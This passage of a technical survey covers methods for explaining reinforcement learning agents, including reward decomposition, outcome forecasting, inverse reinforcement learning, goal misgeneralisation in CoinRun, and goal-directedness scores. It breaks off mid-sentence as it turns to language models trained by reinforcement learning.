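The first N entries each cover one step, and the last covers all later steps. The entries in each action's row add up to its ordinary Q-value, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum.

The agent learns the rows by a variant of Q-learning. Suppose it receives a reward r and arrives in a new state, where the row for the best action is (x₀, x₁, …, x_N). Seen from the previous state, all of those rewards are one step further off. The training target therefore starts with r, moves the other entries one place along and discounts them once more:

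target = (r, γx₀, γx₁, …, γ(x_(N−1) + x_N))

Each entry has to be trained to match its own target. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the row, the entries did not converge to the correct values, because many different rows have the same sum.

In the tests, new networks learned to imitate trained agents for three Atari games, partly from recordings of those agents' play. The new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games, for instance 399 against 387 in Breakout. Training ran about 10% slower than usual.

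The method shows the user a graph of expected reward over the next 40 steps. In one Space Invaders scene, the graph has sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, followed by wider ones because the timing of later shots is less certain. Training caps each reward at 1 in these games, so the height of a peak is also the agent's estimate of its chance of scoring at that step. Where rewards vary in size, the height doesn't give this probability, because an expected reward of 0.5 could be an even chance of 1 point or a one-in-ten chance of 5. The cap also prevents the graph from showing that one alien is worth more than another.

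Subtracting one action's graph from another's shows how the choice changes the expected rewards. In the submarine game Seaquest, the graphs for firing and waiting differed by an early peak and a slightly later one, then coincided. If the agent had waited, it would probably have fired a moment later. Towers and colleagues also made saliency maps for single entries in the row. In Breakout, the expected reward one step ahead depended mostly on the ball, while the one 40 steps ahead depended more on the remaining bricks.

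The retrained copy of the agent chooses its actions by the sum of these forecasts, so they are the copy's own expectations. The copies' total Q-values came close to the originals', but that comparison does not test the timing. A graph could therefore show a reward at a different step from the one where the original agent expected it.

### Probabilities of future events

People may care more about an event, such as running out of fuel, than about the reward attached to it. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, forecast both. Their method leaves the agent as it is and trains a separate predictor for each outcome of interest:

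O_h(s, a) = E[o_h]

o_h is the outcome h steps after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If o_h is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of the event at that step.

The predictor learns running totals first. Q_h is the discounted sum of outcomes from now up to step h, and its training target is:

o₀ + γQ_(h−1)(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would choose in the next state s′. Subtracting neighbouring totals then isolates a single step:

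O_h = (Q_h − Q_(h−1)) / γ^h

Because a′ comes from the policy rather than the recorded data, the predictor can learn from exploratory behaviour and cover actions that the agent would normally reject. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that the single steps can't be learned directly from such data, but the shifted target in temporal reward decomposition learns them that way.

They tested the method on a taxi that must deliver a passenger across a small grid before its fuel runs out. Every move burns one unit of fuel, even the one in ten that fails because of traffic. The user sees a chart with the probability of each event at each step. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finish after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until step 18 or later. A person watching a single journey couldn't tell that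 one unit of fuel changes the taxi's plan.

In another state, the policy goes south and has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel before the drop-off. The charts showed a comparable risk on the longer eastern route, even though the agent would refuel first, so the policy had not simply traded safety for speed.

The world was small enough for the team to calculate the true probabilities. The forecasts' mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, but the largest errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected. Any comparison of two actions relies on the forecasts for a rejected action. Most errors were underestimates because the estimates start at zero, so a chart is more likely to understate a danger than to exaggerate it. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable, which is fair only for typical cases.

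A chart can mislead even when all its numbers are right, because it overlays many possible futures. With 10 units of fuel, refuelling and an early drop-off both have some probability, but they happen on different journeys, since the taxi heads for the petrol station only if it meets traffic early on. As with CrystalBox, the policy doesn't use the forecasts to choose its actions, so if the agent has misjudged the traffic, the chart will show the consequences without showing that the agent made a mistake.

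### Recording the agent's expectations during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that it is generally impossible to work out from a trained agent's Q-values what it expects to happen. In their counterexample, an agent first goes up or down. On either branch it then chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, with no discounting. Both branches are worth 2, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever branch the agent expects to take, and the route can't be worked out from that value.

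The example does not fully support Yau and colleagues' conclusion that no method applied after training can explain an agent's intended outcomes. Someone who also has the policy and a simulator can watch which branch the agent takes, and both CrystalBox and Ruggeri's predictors make forecasts for finished policies. But these methods cannot recover the experience behind a mistaken Q-value. One of Yau's blackjack agents learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience and overestimated its risk of going bust, so it stopped drawing cards too early. Simulating more hands would show the true risk, not the overestimate that made the agent cautious.

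Their remedy is to record expectations while the agent learns. Alongside its Q-values, the agent keeps a *belief map*, H, which estimates how often it will visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1_(s,a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

This is the Q-learning update with the reward replaced by 1_(s,a), a marker for the state and action the agent has just visited. The next action a* is the one with the highest Q-value. For the car that passes the red light in the oncoming lane, the map would look like this:

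| State and action | Discounted visits | Reward | Contribution to Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the light, swing out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the oncoming lane, pass the light | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Past the light, drive to the destination | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 |

The contributions add up to the Q-value of 8.1. The map also shows the oncoming lane, while reward decomposition showed the designer only a suspicious zero for red-light penalties. In their own taxi environment, Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the best and second-best actions and found two different routes of equal value. The Q-values alone could not have distinguished these routes.

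The Q-values and the belief map stay consistent throughout training if both are tables that start at zero, because every update changes them in the same way. The proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Neural networks start from random numbers, so the guarantee no longer holds, and Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame the wrong party for an accident. Size is also an obstacle, since a full table for their taxi world, with 500 states and six actions, would have nine million entries. The map also loses the timing that temporal reward decomposition keeps, since 0.81 could mean a visit that is certain to happen in two steps or an 81% chance of a visit now.

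The term "intended outcome" overstates what the map contains, which is safer to read as a list of what the agent expects than of what it is trying to achieve. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about and act because of that belief. An agent that never plans ahead could arguably meet this definition, but only in a loose sense of "belief", because it has no model of what its actions lead to. Duff's second test counts an effect as intended if the action would have failed without it. By this test, the car intends to arrive but not to be in the oncoming lane, even though the lane has the larger number in the map.

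### Comparing the consequences of two actions

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. In 2018, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed answering such questions by simulating both courses of action. Their example is an agent crossing a grid that contains a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right as far as the wall and then up. The system answers in four steps:

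1. It turns the user's alternative into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions the user named. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour.
2. It runs both policies through a model of the environment, assuming the most likely next state at every step.
3. Classifiers translate the resulting states into terms such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest".
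4. It reports the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

The simulator produces the consequences, and the agent's Q-values only help to choose the actions. The second step is the weak point because, as Ruggeri and colleagues object, the most likely path can leave out much of what might happen. In their taxi example, each move succeeds nine times out of ten, so the most likely journey never meets traffic. The simulation would show the southbound taxi delivering its passenger, but not that it runs out of fuel about half the time.

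Kim and colleagues widen the range of alternatives in TalkToAgent. A user can ask what would happen if the agent held one action for a while, behaved more conservatively or gave way to a simple on-off controller. For the controller, the language model writes the code and checks that it does what the user asked. For "conservative", the language model picks a number α between 0 and 1, and the system smooths the agent's actions:

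new action = previous new action + α(agent's action − previous new action)

The simulator's answer can be no more accurate than this translation. Here "conservative" means changing the pumps slowly, but a plant operator might use it to mean keeping the tanks well below full.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show the two outcomes as video. At each step of a simulated motorway drive, their system COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy for seven more steps, and then rewinds. The viewer sees the real car and, alongside it, a red rectangle where the car would have gone. To choose the scenes, COViz looks for the largest gap between the agent's value estimates for the two end states:

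importance = |V(end of chosen path) − V(end of alternative path)|

The pictures therefore come from a simulator, but the agent's estimates determine which alternatives and scenes the viewer sees. A driver can often undo one odd move within a few seconds, so a viewer may wrongly conclude that the choice didn't matter. When the researchers chose scenes by the gap in Q-values between actions, the two paths came out almost identical. The researchers suggest forcing several actions in a row instead of one. The videos also don't explain why the agent preferred its path, so the researchers combined them with reward decomposition.

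Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, put the comparison into words. They train an *influence predictor* for each source of reward, such as the goal or a flight of stairs, on the same experience as the agent:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

When a user suggests another route, the system simulates both, averages each predictor's output along each route and turns the differences into a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

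The sentence overstates what the predictors measure. The formula is HRA's rule with the minus signs removed, so it assumes the agent will always take the next action that brings it closest to the reward source, even when that source is a penalty. The stairs predictor estimates how soon an agent could fall if it tried to. An agent that walks past the stairs every day without falling would still get a high score. In the grid world where the team first tested the method, the predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99, so a penalty of 1 five steps away counted as 0.03 for the predictor and 0.95 for the agent. "Up is closer to the stairs" would be a more accurate explanation.

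The team tested faithfulness by adding the positive predictors, subtracting the negative ones and checking whether the agent took the action with the highest result. In the grid world, it did so in 72% of cases, and in 83% of those where at least one predictor was above 0.1. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the combined predictors came within about 3% of the agent's own value estimates over nine runs. The closer match may be because the Crafter predictors learned by a different algorithm, which estimates the rewards that follow from the agent's actual behaviour.

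### Dividing expected reward among features of the state

The methods above look forward from an action. Shapley values address a different question, namely which features of the present state account for the expected reward. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings by averaging how much each player adds over every order in which the players could join:

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

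Here the players are the n features of the state, C runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(C) is the expected reward when the agent observes only the features in C.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a car that follows road signs. At one junction, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. Turning left earns 9 points in total, and turning right takes the car off the map and earns −1. A car that could not see the sign would turn at random and earn 4 on average, so the sign is worth 5 points. If the car uses only the direction, the direction gets all 5. If either the direction or the distance alone would be enough for the car to choose the correct turn, each gets 2.5. At an earlier junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes,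 so the sign gets no credit for the reward even though it determines which way the car turns.

This kind of explanation concerns what the agent achieves by using a feature. Applying Shapley values to an estimate of the reward may give quite different results. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected reward is zero in every position. No square affects the estimate, and every Shapley value is therefore zero. When Beechey and colleagues instead explained what the agent achieves in one position, most of the credit went to the two opposing marks that it had to block. Several earlier studies applied the SHAP tool to an agent's value estimates, and Beechey and colleagues warn that it is a mistake to read such results as reasons for the agent's behaviour.

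Explaining an agent's estimate can start from the agent's prediction. Explaining what the agent achieves requires a new calculation or simulation of how well it would do if it couldn't see certain features, and its policy doesn't specify how it would act in that case. Beechey and colleagues therefore average the agent's choices over the states it visits that share the features it can still see. As a result, two features that always occur together get equal credit, even if the policy doesn't depend on one of them.

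The calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. A Minesweeper board of 16 squares has 65,536 sets, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the limit for exact calculation. The Tartu driving policies, with hundreds of inputs, would need approximations.

Even exact Shapley values do not reveal an agent's internal reasoning, and people can easily read too much into them. In an earlier paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's x and y coordinates and published an interpretation of the swapped numbers. They later wrote that this interpretation was not entirely incorrect but considered only some of the ways the features interact.

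## Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour

The methods described so far need the agent's reward function, its value estimates or a chance to run its policy in a simulator. An auditor may have none of these, only recordings of the trained agent. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for finding a reward function that would account for the recorded behaviour. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score.

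An engineer who only wants a machine to copy good driving doesn't need to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that explaining an agent's behaviour is more demanding, because the inferred reward has to match what the agent is pursuing. This is difficult because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

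### From choices to rewards

Any inference of this kind needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent with a given reward function would act. The simplest one is that the agent always takes a best action. Under this assumption, however, a single slip would rule out the true reward function. A popular alternative makes high-scoring behaviour more likely without making it certain. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that goes back to work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008:

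p(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ))

Here τ is a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions, and R(τ) is the reward it collects under the reward function R. An observer can then update their belief in each candidate reward function by Bayes' rule:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) p(R)

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B. A's reward is 1 point higher than B's under one hypothesis and 1 point lower under the other. The robot would take A with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the robot take A once should assign the first hypothesis a probability of 73%. Each further choice of A multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. After three choices of A in total, the odds are about 20 to 1, or 95%.

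These percentages depend heavily on the model, which treats every choice as an independent, noisy draw. Many trained policies are deterministic and take the same route every time they start from the same state. Watching such a robot twice more would add no information, yet the calculation would still raise the figure from 73% to 95%. The size of the difference is also uncertain. Under the model, the robot would choose A three times in a row with probability 98% if A were better by 5 points, compared with 39% if A were better by 1 point. If the robot never takes B, the data put no upper limit on how much better A might be.

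Two relatives of this model are common. *Boltzmann rationality* applies the same idea to single actions, using the Q-values of the best policy:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. *Maximum causal entropy* assumes instead that the agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably, which favours plans that still work after a mistake. Skalse and Abate compare such an agent to a traveller who takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several connections, because the harm from missing a connection would outweigh the time saved.

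### Why the answer is not unique

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem formally in 2000. They assumed that the observer knows the agent's whole policy π, that the policy is optimal and that rewards depend only on the state. A candidate reward function then passes if, in every state, the action the agent takes is worth at least as much as any other:

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and action a

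Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities, which a computer can solve easily. But many different reward functions satisfy them. Any constant reward function, such as one that gives zero everywhere, always does, because all actions are then equally good, so any behaviour is optimal, including the behaviour observed.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour over others. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes their rule as favouring reward functions under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, with a penalty that encourages zero rewards in most states. This gives a definite and fairly readable answer, but the preference is the researcher's choice and no behaviour supports it.

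Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by 2, or adding 3 to each, changes the units and not the goal. *Potential-based shaping* can change what a reward function appears to mean. It gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for every move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any route, the agent gains the potential of each state on arrival and loses it on departure, and after discounting the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state is left over:

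Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. For the car at the red light, with γ = 0.9, suppose the oncoming lane has a potential of 100 or −100 and every other state has a potential of 0:

| Step | Original reward | Lane potential +100 | Lane potential −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing into the oncoming lane | 0 | 90 | −90 |
| Pass the light | 0 | −100 | 100 |
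| Drive to the destination | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discounted total | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Braking and driving through on red never involve the oncoming lane, so they are still worth 7.29 and 1. The car swings out under all three reward functions, so nobody could tell the functions apart by watching it. But someone who read the reward function would conclude that the car is fond of the oncoming lane in the +100 version and dreads it in the −100 version.

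Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that several reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour equally well even with unlimited data (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

Skalse and Abate later worked out exactly which reward functions are indistinguishable under each of the standard behavioural models. Besides shaping, they identify an ambiguity that arises when an action can lead to several outcomes by chance. Only the average reward affects the agent's behaviour, so reward can move from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. An outcome that never happens can have any reward. If a car has only driven on dry roads, its behaviour gives no information about the reward for sliding across a junction on ice.

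How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its reward function depends on the behavioural model. An agent that always acts optimally reveals which policies are best, but not how it would rank the rest. A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent reveals the ranking of every policy, because it makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. For such an agent, Skalse and Abate consider the remaining ambiguity unproblematic as long as nobody uses the inferred reward outside the environment it came from. That is reassuring for someone who wants to train a copy of the agent, but someone who wants to read the reward as an explanation still has the problem shown in the table, since all three columns rank every policy identically.

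Even the ranking is unreliable outside the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the environment's dynamics change at all, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour include some that differ as much as their measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The −100 column shows how such a small change can matter. With γ lowered from 0.9 to 0.89, the 90-point penalty for swinging out is no longer fully offset, and the manoeuvre is worth 6.92 against 7.05 for braking. A new car trained on that reward function would wait at the light. Under the original reward function, swinging out would still be worth more than braking, at 7.92 against 7.05.

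### What extra environments and assumptions restore

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity covers constant rewards and changes of units, and no experiment can remove it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two different goals lead to the same behaviour in the environment where someone watched the agent, and watching it in a new environment can tell them apart.

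In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations predict the same moves in the first maze. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In a further maze, the agent settles for y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows how rewarding y is.

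If the experimenter could build any environment at all, a short series of tests would recover the reward of every state to any chosen accuracy, apart from the units. The tests work like this:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and similar rounds find the worst.
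2. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst state.
3. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of the best state, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from worst to best.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic case, a grid of 100 squares where the experimenter can only move walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Methods that watched the agent in a single maze did badly. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. Picking each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the true one.

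These results rely on strong assumptions. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, which excludes nearly all shaping, because shaping attaches points to moves between states. Without that restriction, new mazes wouldn't be enough to identify the reward, because the original and shaped rewards make the same behaviour optimal under any dynamics if the discount factor stays the same. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment it meets. A planner that recalculates its route would do so, but a neural network trained in one maze may walk into the new wall, which would show a limit of its training rather than its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list the conditions for identifying a goal by experiment as full observability, optimal behaviour, perfect generalisation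 to new environments and an observer who can design those environments.

An agent's mistaken beliefs can also make its goal harder to infer, because behaviour depends on both. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks the motorway as the delivery address. Someone who assumed the map was right would infer a very strange goal. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model, so nobody can recover both from behaviour without further assumptions.

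If we know either an agent's goal or its beliefs about its environment, we can infer the other from its behaviour. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt for agents whose goal is known. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of that factor and notes where the agent switches treatments. At that point, the two treatments must have equal expected value for the agent, which gives an equation for how effective it believes each one to be. If the agent responds optimally to a wide enough range of such changes, repeating this procedure recovers the causal structure of its environment. The theorem covers only cases in which the decision doesn't alter the factors that determine the score, so it does not apply directly to a car in traffic.

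### When the behavioural model is wrong

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. In practice this is a guess, and Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong guesses do no harm:

| Assumed behaviour | What a complete policy reveals | Errors that leave this intact |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | Which policies are best | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | A wrong value of β |
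| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

The Boltzmann model works for a wider range of agents if the observer only needs to know which policies are best. The agent then only has to try every action sometimes and take the best ones most often. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of the environment's dynamics, and even a mild error in either can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

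This matters less to developers than to outsiders, because a developer knows the discount factor and has the simulator, whereas an auditor with recordings has to guess both that factor and how the environment works. Much of the research has been about people, whose behaviour is harder to model because they don't discount the future by a constant factor and often avoid risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour produced large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. Skalse and Abate's own proofs concern the worst case, so a typical error may be smaller.

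*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an observer could learn the behavioural model from the same data by favouring the simplest combination of a goal and a way of pursuing it. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a preference for joint simplicity always leaves degenerate solutions that don't solve the problem. For example, the car that swings into the oncoming lane might be a competent driver that wants to arrive, or a perfectly incompetent driver that wants never to arrive and gets every decision wrong. Both descriptions predict the same drive, and the second is hardly longer than the first. People rule out the second because they already assume that drivers are roughly competent, an assumption about the agent that they didn't learn from this drive.

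The assumption that the agent is competent is usually sound for trained agents, since training selects for competence. But this means being good at collecting the training reward in the training environment, which an agent can do without having learned the goal its designers intended.

### The training reward and the learned goal

Inferring a reward function can be useful even when the developer has the training reward. The best-known evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

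The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The reward function was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level, so the rewards did not favour either goal. In Amin and Singh's terms, this is experimental ambiguity, and moving the coin was the experiment that resolved it.

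A second test is directly relevant to explanations based on value estimates. The agent had an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was high at the end of the level and hardly changed when a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent acting on it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got there.

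So the agent's goal was the coin according to the training reward, the wall according to the critic, and moving right according to its behaviour. An explanation based on the critic would have correctly warned a developer that the coin didn't matter to the agent, but would have wrongly identified the wall as its goal. The Tartu driving policies have the same split between estimating value and choosing actions, so their value estimates may not accurately reflect their choices either.

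The effect appeared in other games too. A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third was rewarded for opening chests in training levels that had twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Arghal and colleagues found a weaker effect of this kind in a language model agent, which picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

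Varied training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the same result, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The maze required more variation, as the mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports another remedy, in which the agent kept learning in the test levels without any reward information and came to pursue the coin. Unlike the original agent, it could see coins in new places before its goal was settled.

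These are small games, and their designers built them to produce the failure. They show that a training reward can misdescribe a trained agent, but not how often this happens. According to Levine's 2026 survey, there is not yet a theory that can predict an agent's effective goal from its training. Until there is one, a developer who explains an agent by its training reward is stating a hypothesis and needs to test it on the agent.

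### Testing a reward by how well it predicts

One such test is to ask how well the proposed reward predicts what the agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a score. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The score compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing:

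score = max over β of E[Σ (log p_β(action | state) − log(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions, and p_β is the behaviour expected of an agent that pursues the proposed goal with reliability β. E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour, and the sum runs over its decisions.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The proposed goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With the best-fitting β, the model gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between the two sides gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

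In the route example, the assumed size of the reward affected how well it fitted. Searching over β removes this problem, because doubling the value of the cheese halves the best β and leaves the score at 0.19. The method also allows negative values of β, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. A high score therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse wants it or avoids it.

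MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a small grid where an agent must reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. In another experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and measured agents that were optimal for each version. The score for the true reward fell as the goal got wider, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent is trying. They also used a neural network to search for the reward that best predicted the behaviour, and the score for that reward stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so a reward for that square alone predicted its moves better than the reward it was optimal for. A reward that predicts behaviour better is therefore not necessarily closer to the one that shaped the agent.

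The score also depends on which variables the proposed goal can include. If they include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets a perfect score, because the agent's goal could be to do exactly what it did. If they leave out something the agent's actual goal depends on, the score will be misleadingly low. A low score can also come from lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps failing may be pursuing the goal as best it can.

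The score's main weakness as a test of explanations is that it covers only the situations in which someone measures it. On the original CoinRun levels, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end would get the same score, because the two always coincide. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour well when the environment changes, while a spurious one should stop, but they leave that test to future work. Their method also requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough, and they expect it to need a great deal of computation in large environments.

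Langosco and colleagues use a related comparison to distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from a broken one. They calculate how probable a trajectory is if the program is an agent pursuing some goal, and if it is a "device" that follows fixed responses. In a small grid world, one policy reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and its probability of being an agent was more than 99.9%. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and its probability was about 7%. Both would have earned little reward, but a developer would need to fix them in different ways.

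### Making an inferred reward legible

Researchers often represent an inferred reward as a neural network, because a weighted sum of a few chosen features may not capture the task. The reward is then opaque, like the policy it was meant to explain. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) reviews several ways to make such a reward readable.

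One way to make an inferred reward function understandable is to learn it in a readable form from the start. Bewley and Lecue fit the reward as a decision tree, so that a person can follow a few tests, such as "is the car in its own lane?", to the number at the end of the branch. Another approach trains a tree to imitate a finished reward network, but the tree only approximates the network, just as a tree fitted to a policy only approximates the policy. Wehner and colleagues caution that readable forms can make the reward less accurate.

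Many reward functions can be equivalent, so a person may as well read the simplest. Jenner and Gleave's 2022 method transforms a learned reward function into an equivalent one that is easier to understand. In the earlier table, this would mean replacing the columns with −90 and 100 with the one in which the only reward is 10 for arriving. A reader is much less likely to misunderstand that version. But its simplicity is not evidence that it is closer to what the agent learned, and the equivalence fails if the discount factor changes.

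Wehner and colleagues leave the reward network unchanged and explain it with examples. Each example pairs a stretch of behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state, and gives the average reward for both. In their illustration, a car that drives straight receives 4 and the same car swerving towards the next lane receives 2, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving. The system looks for pairs that differ clearly in reward but little in behaviour, start at an important moment, are short and realistic, and don't repeat earlier examples. One version finds the alternatives with a tree search. A faster version makes the agent deviate for a few steps and then lets it continue as usual.

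The team tested this in a grid world where a player rescues people from a burning building. They inferred a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations and produced examples to explain it. They then used a second neural network in place of a human reader, training it on 800 examples and testing how well it predicted the rewards for stretches of behaviour it had not seen. It learned the most from the tree search's examples and the least from random ones, but the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards never exceeded 0.60. The feature most closely linked to an example's usefulness was a large difference in reward between its two stretches of behaviour.

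The study used a network in place of people and tested only one reward function in one small world. The network worked from 46 measurements chosen by the researchers, such as the average distance from an object, and it could process 800 examples far more easily than a person can. The researchers found the reward function itself hard to understand because it often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

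Shaping creates another risk for explanations made of short excerpts. The added points cancel over a whole journey, but an excerpt of two or three steps may end before they do. Suppose the inferred reward function for the car at the red light is the −100 version. An excerpt that ends in the oncoming lane has a reward of −90, while one of the car braking has a reward of 0. A reader would conclude that the reward function discourages entering that lane, when it makes swinging out the best choice. Simplifying the reward function before choosing the excerpts would reduce this risk, as would continuing both excerpts until they reach the same state.

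## Inferring the goals of language models trained by reinforcement learning

We can usually list the possible goals of a car or a maze-running agent, but this is much harder for a language model because it produces text. Being helpful, sounding confident, writing at length and agreeing with the user could all lead to much the same answer.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the actions are the tokens it could add, and the network assigns each action a probability. The network is therefore a policy in the same sense as the car's. The reward often arrives only when the response is complete, so researchers tend to treat the whole response y to a prompt x as one action, with probability π(y | x).

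Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers often train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which responses people prefer. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, stress this need for reward models built from human data when they compare language models with conventional reinforcement learning. A typical training reward is:

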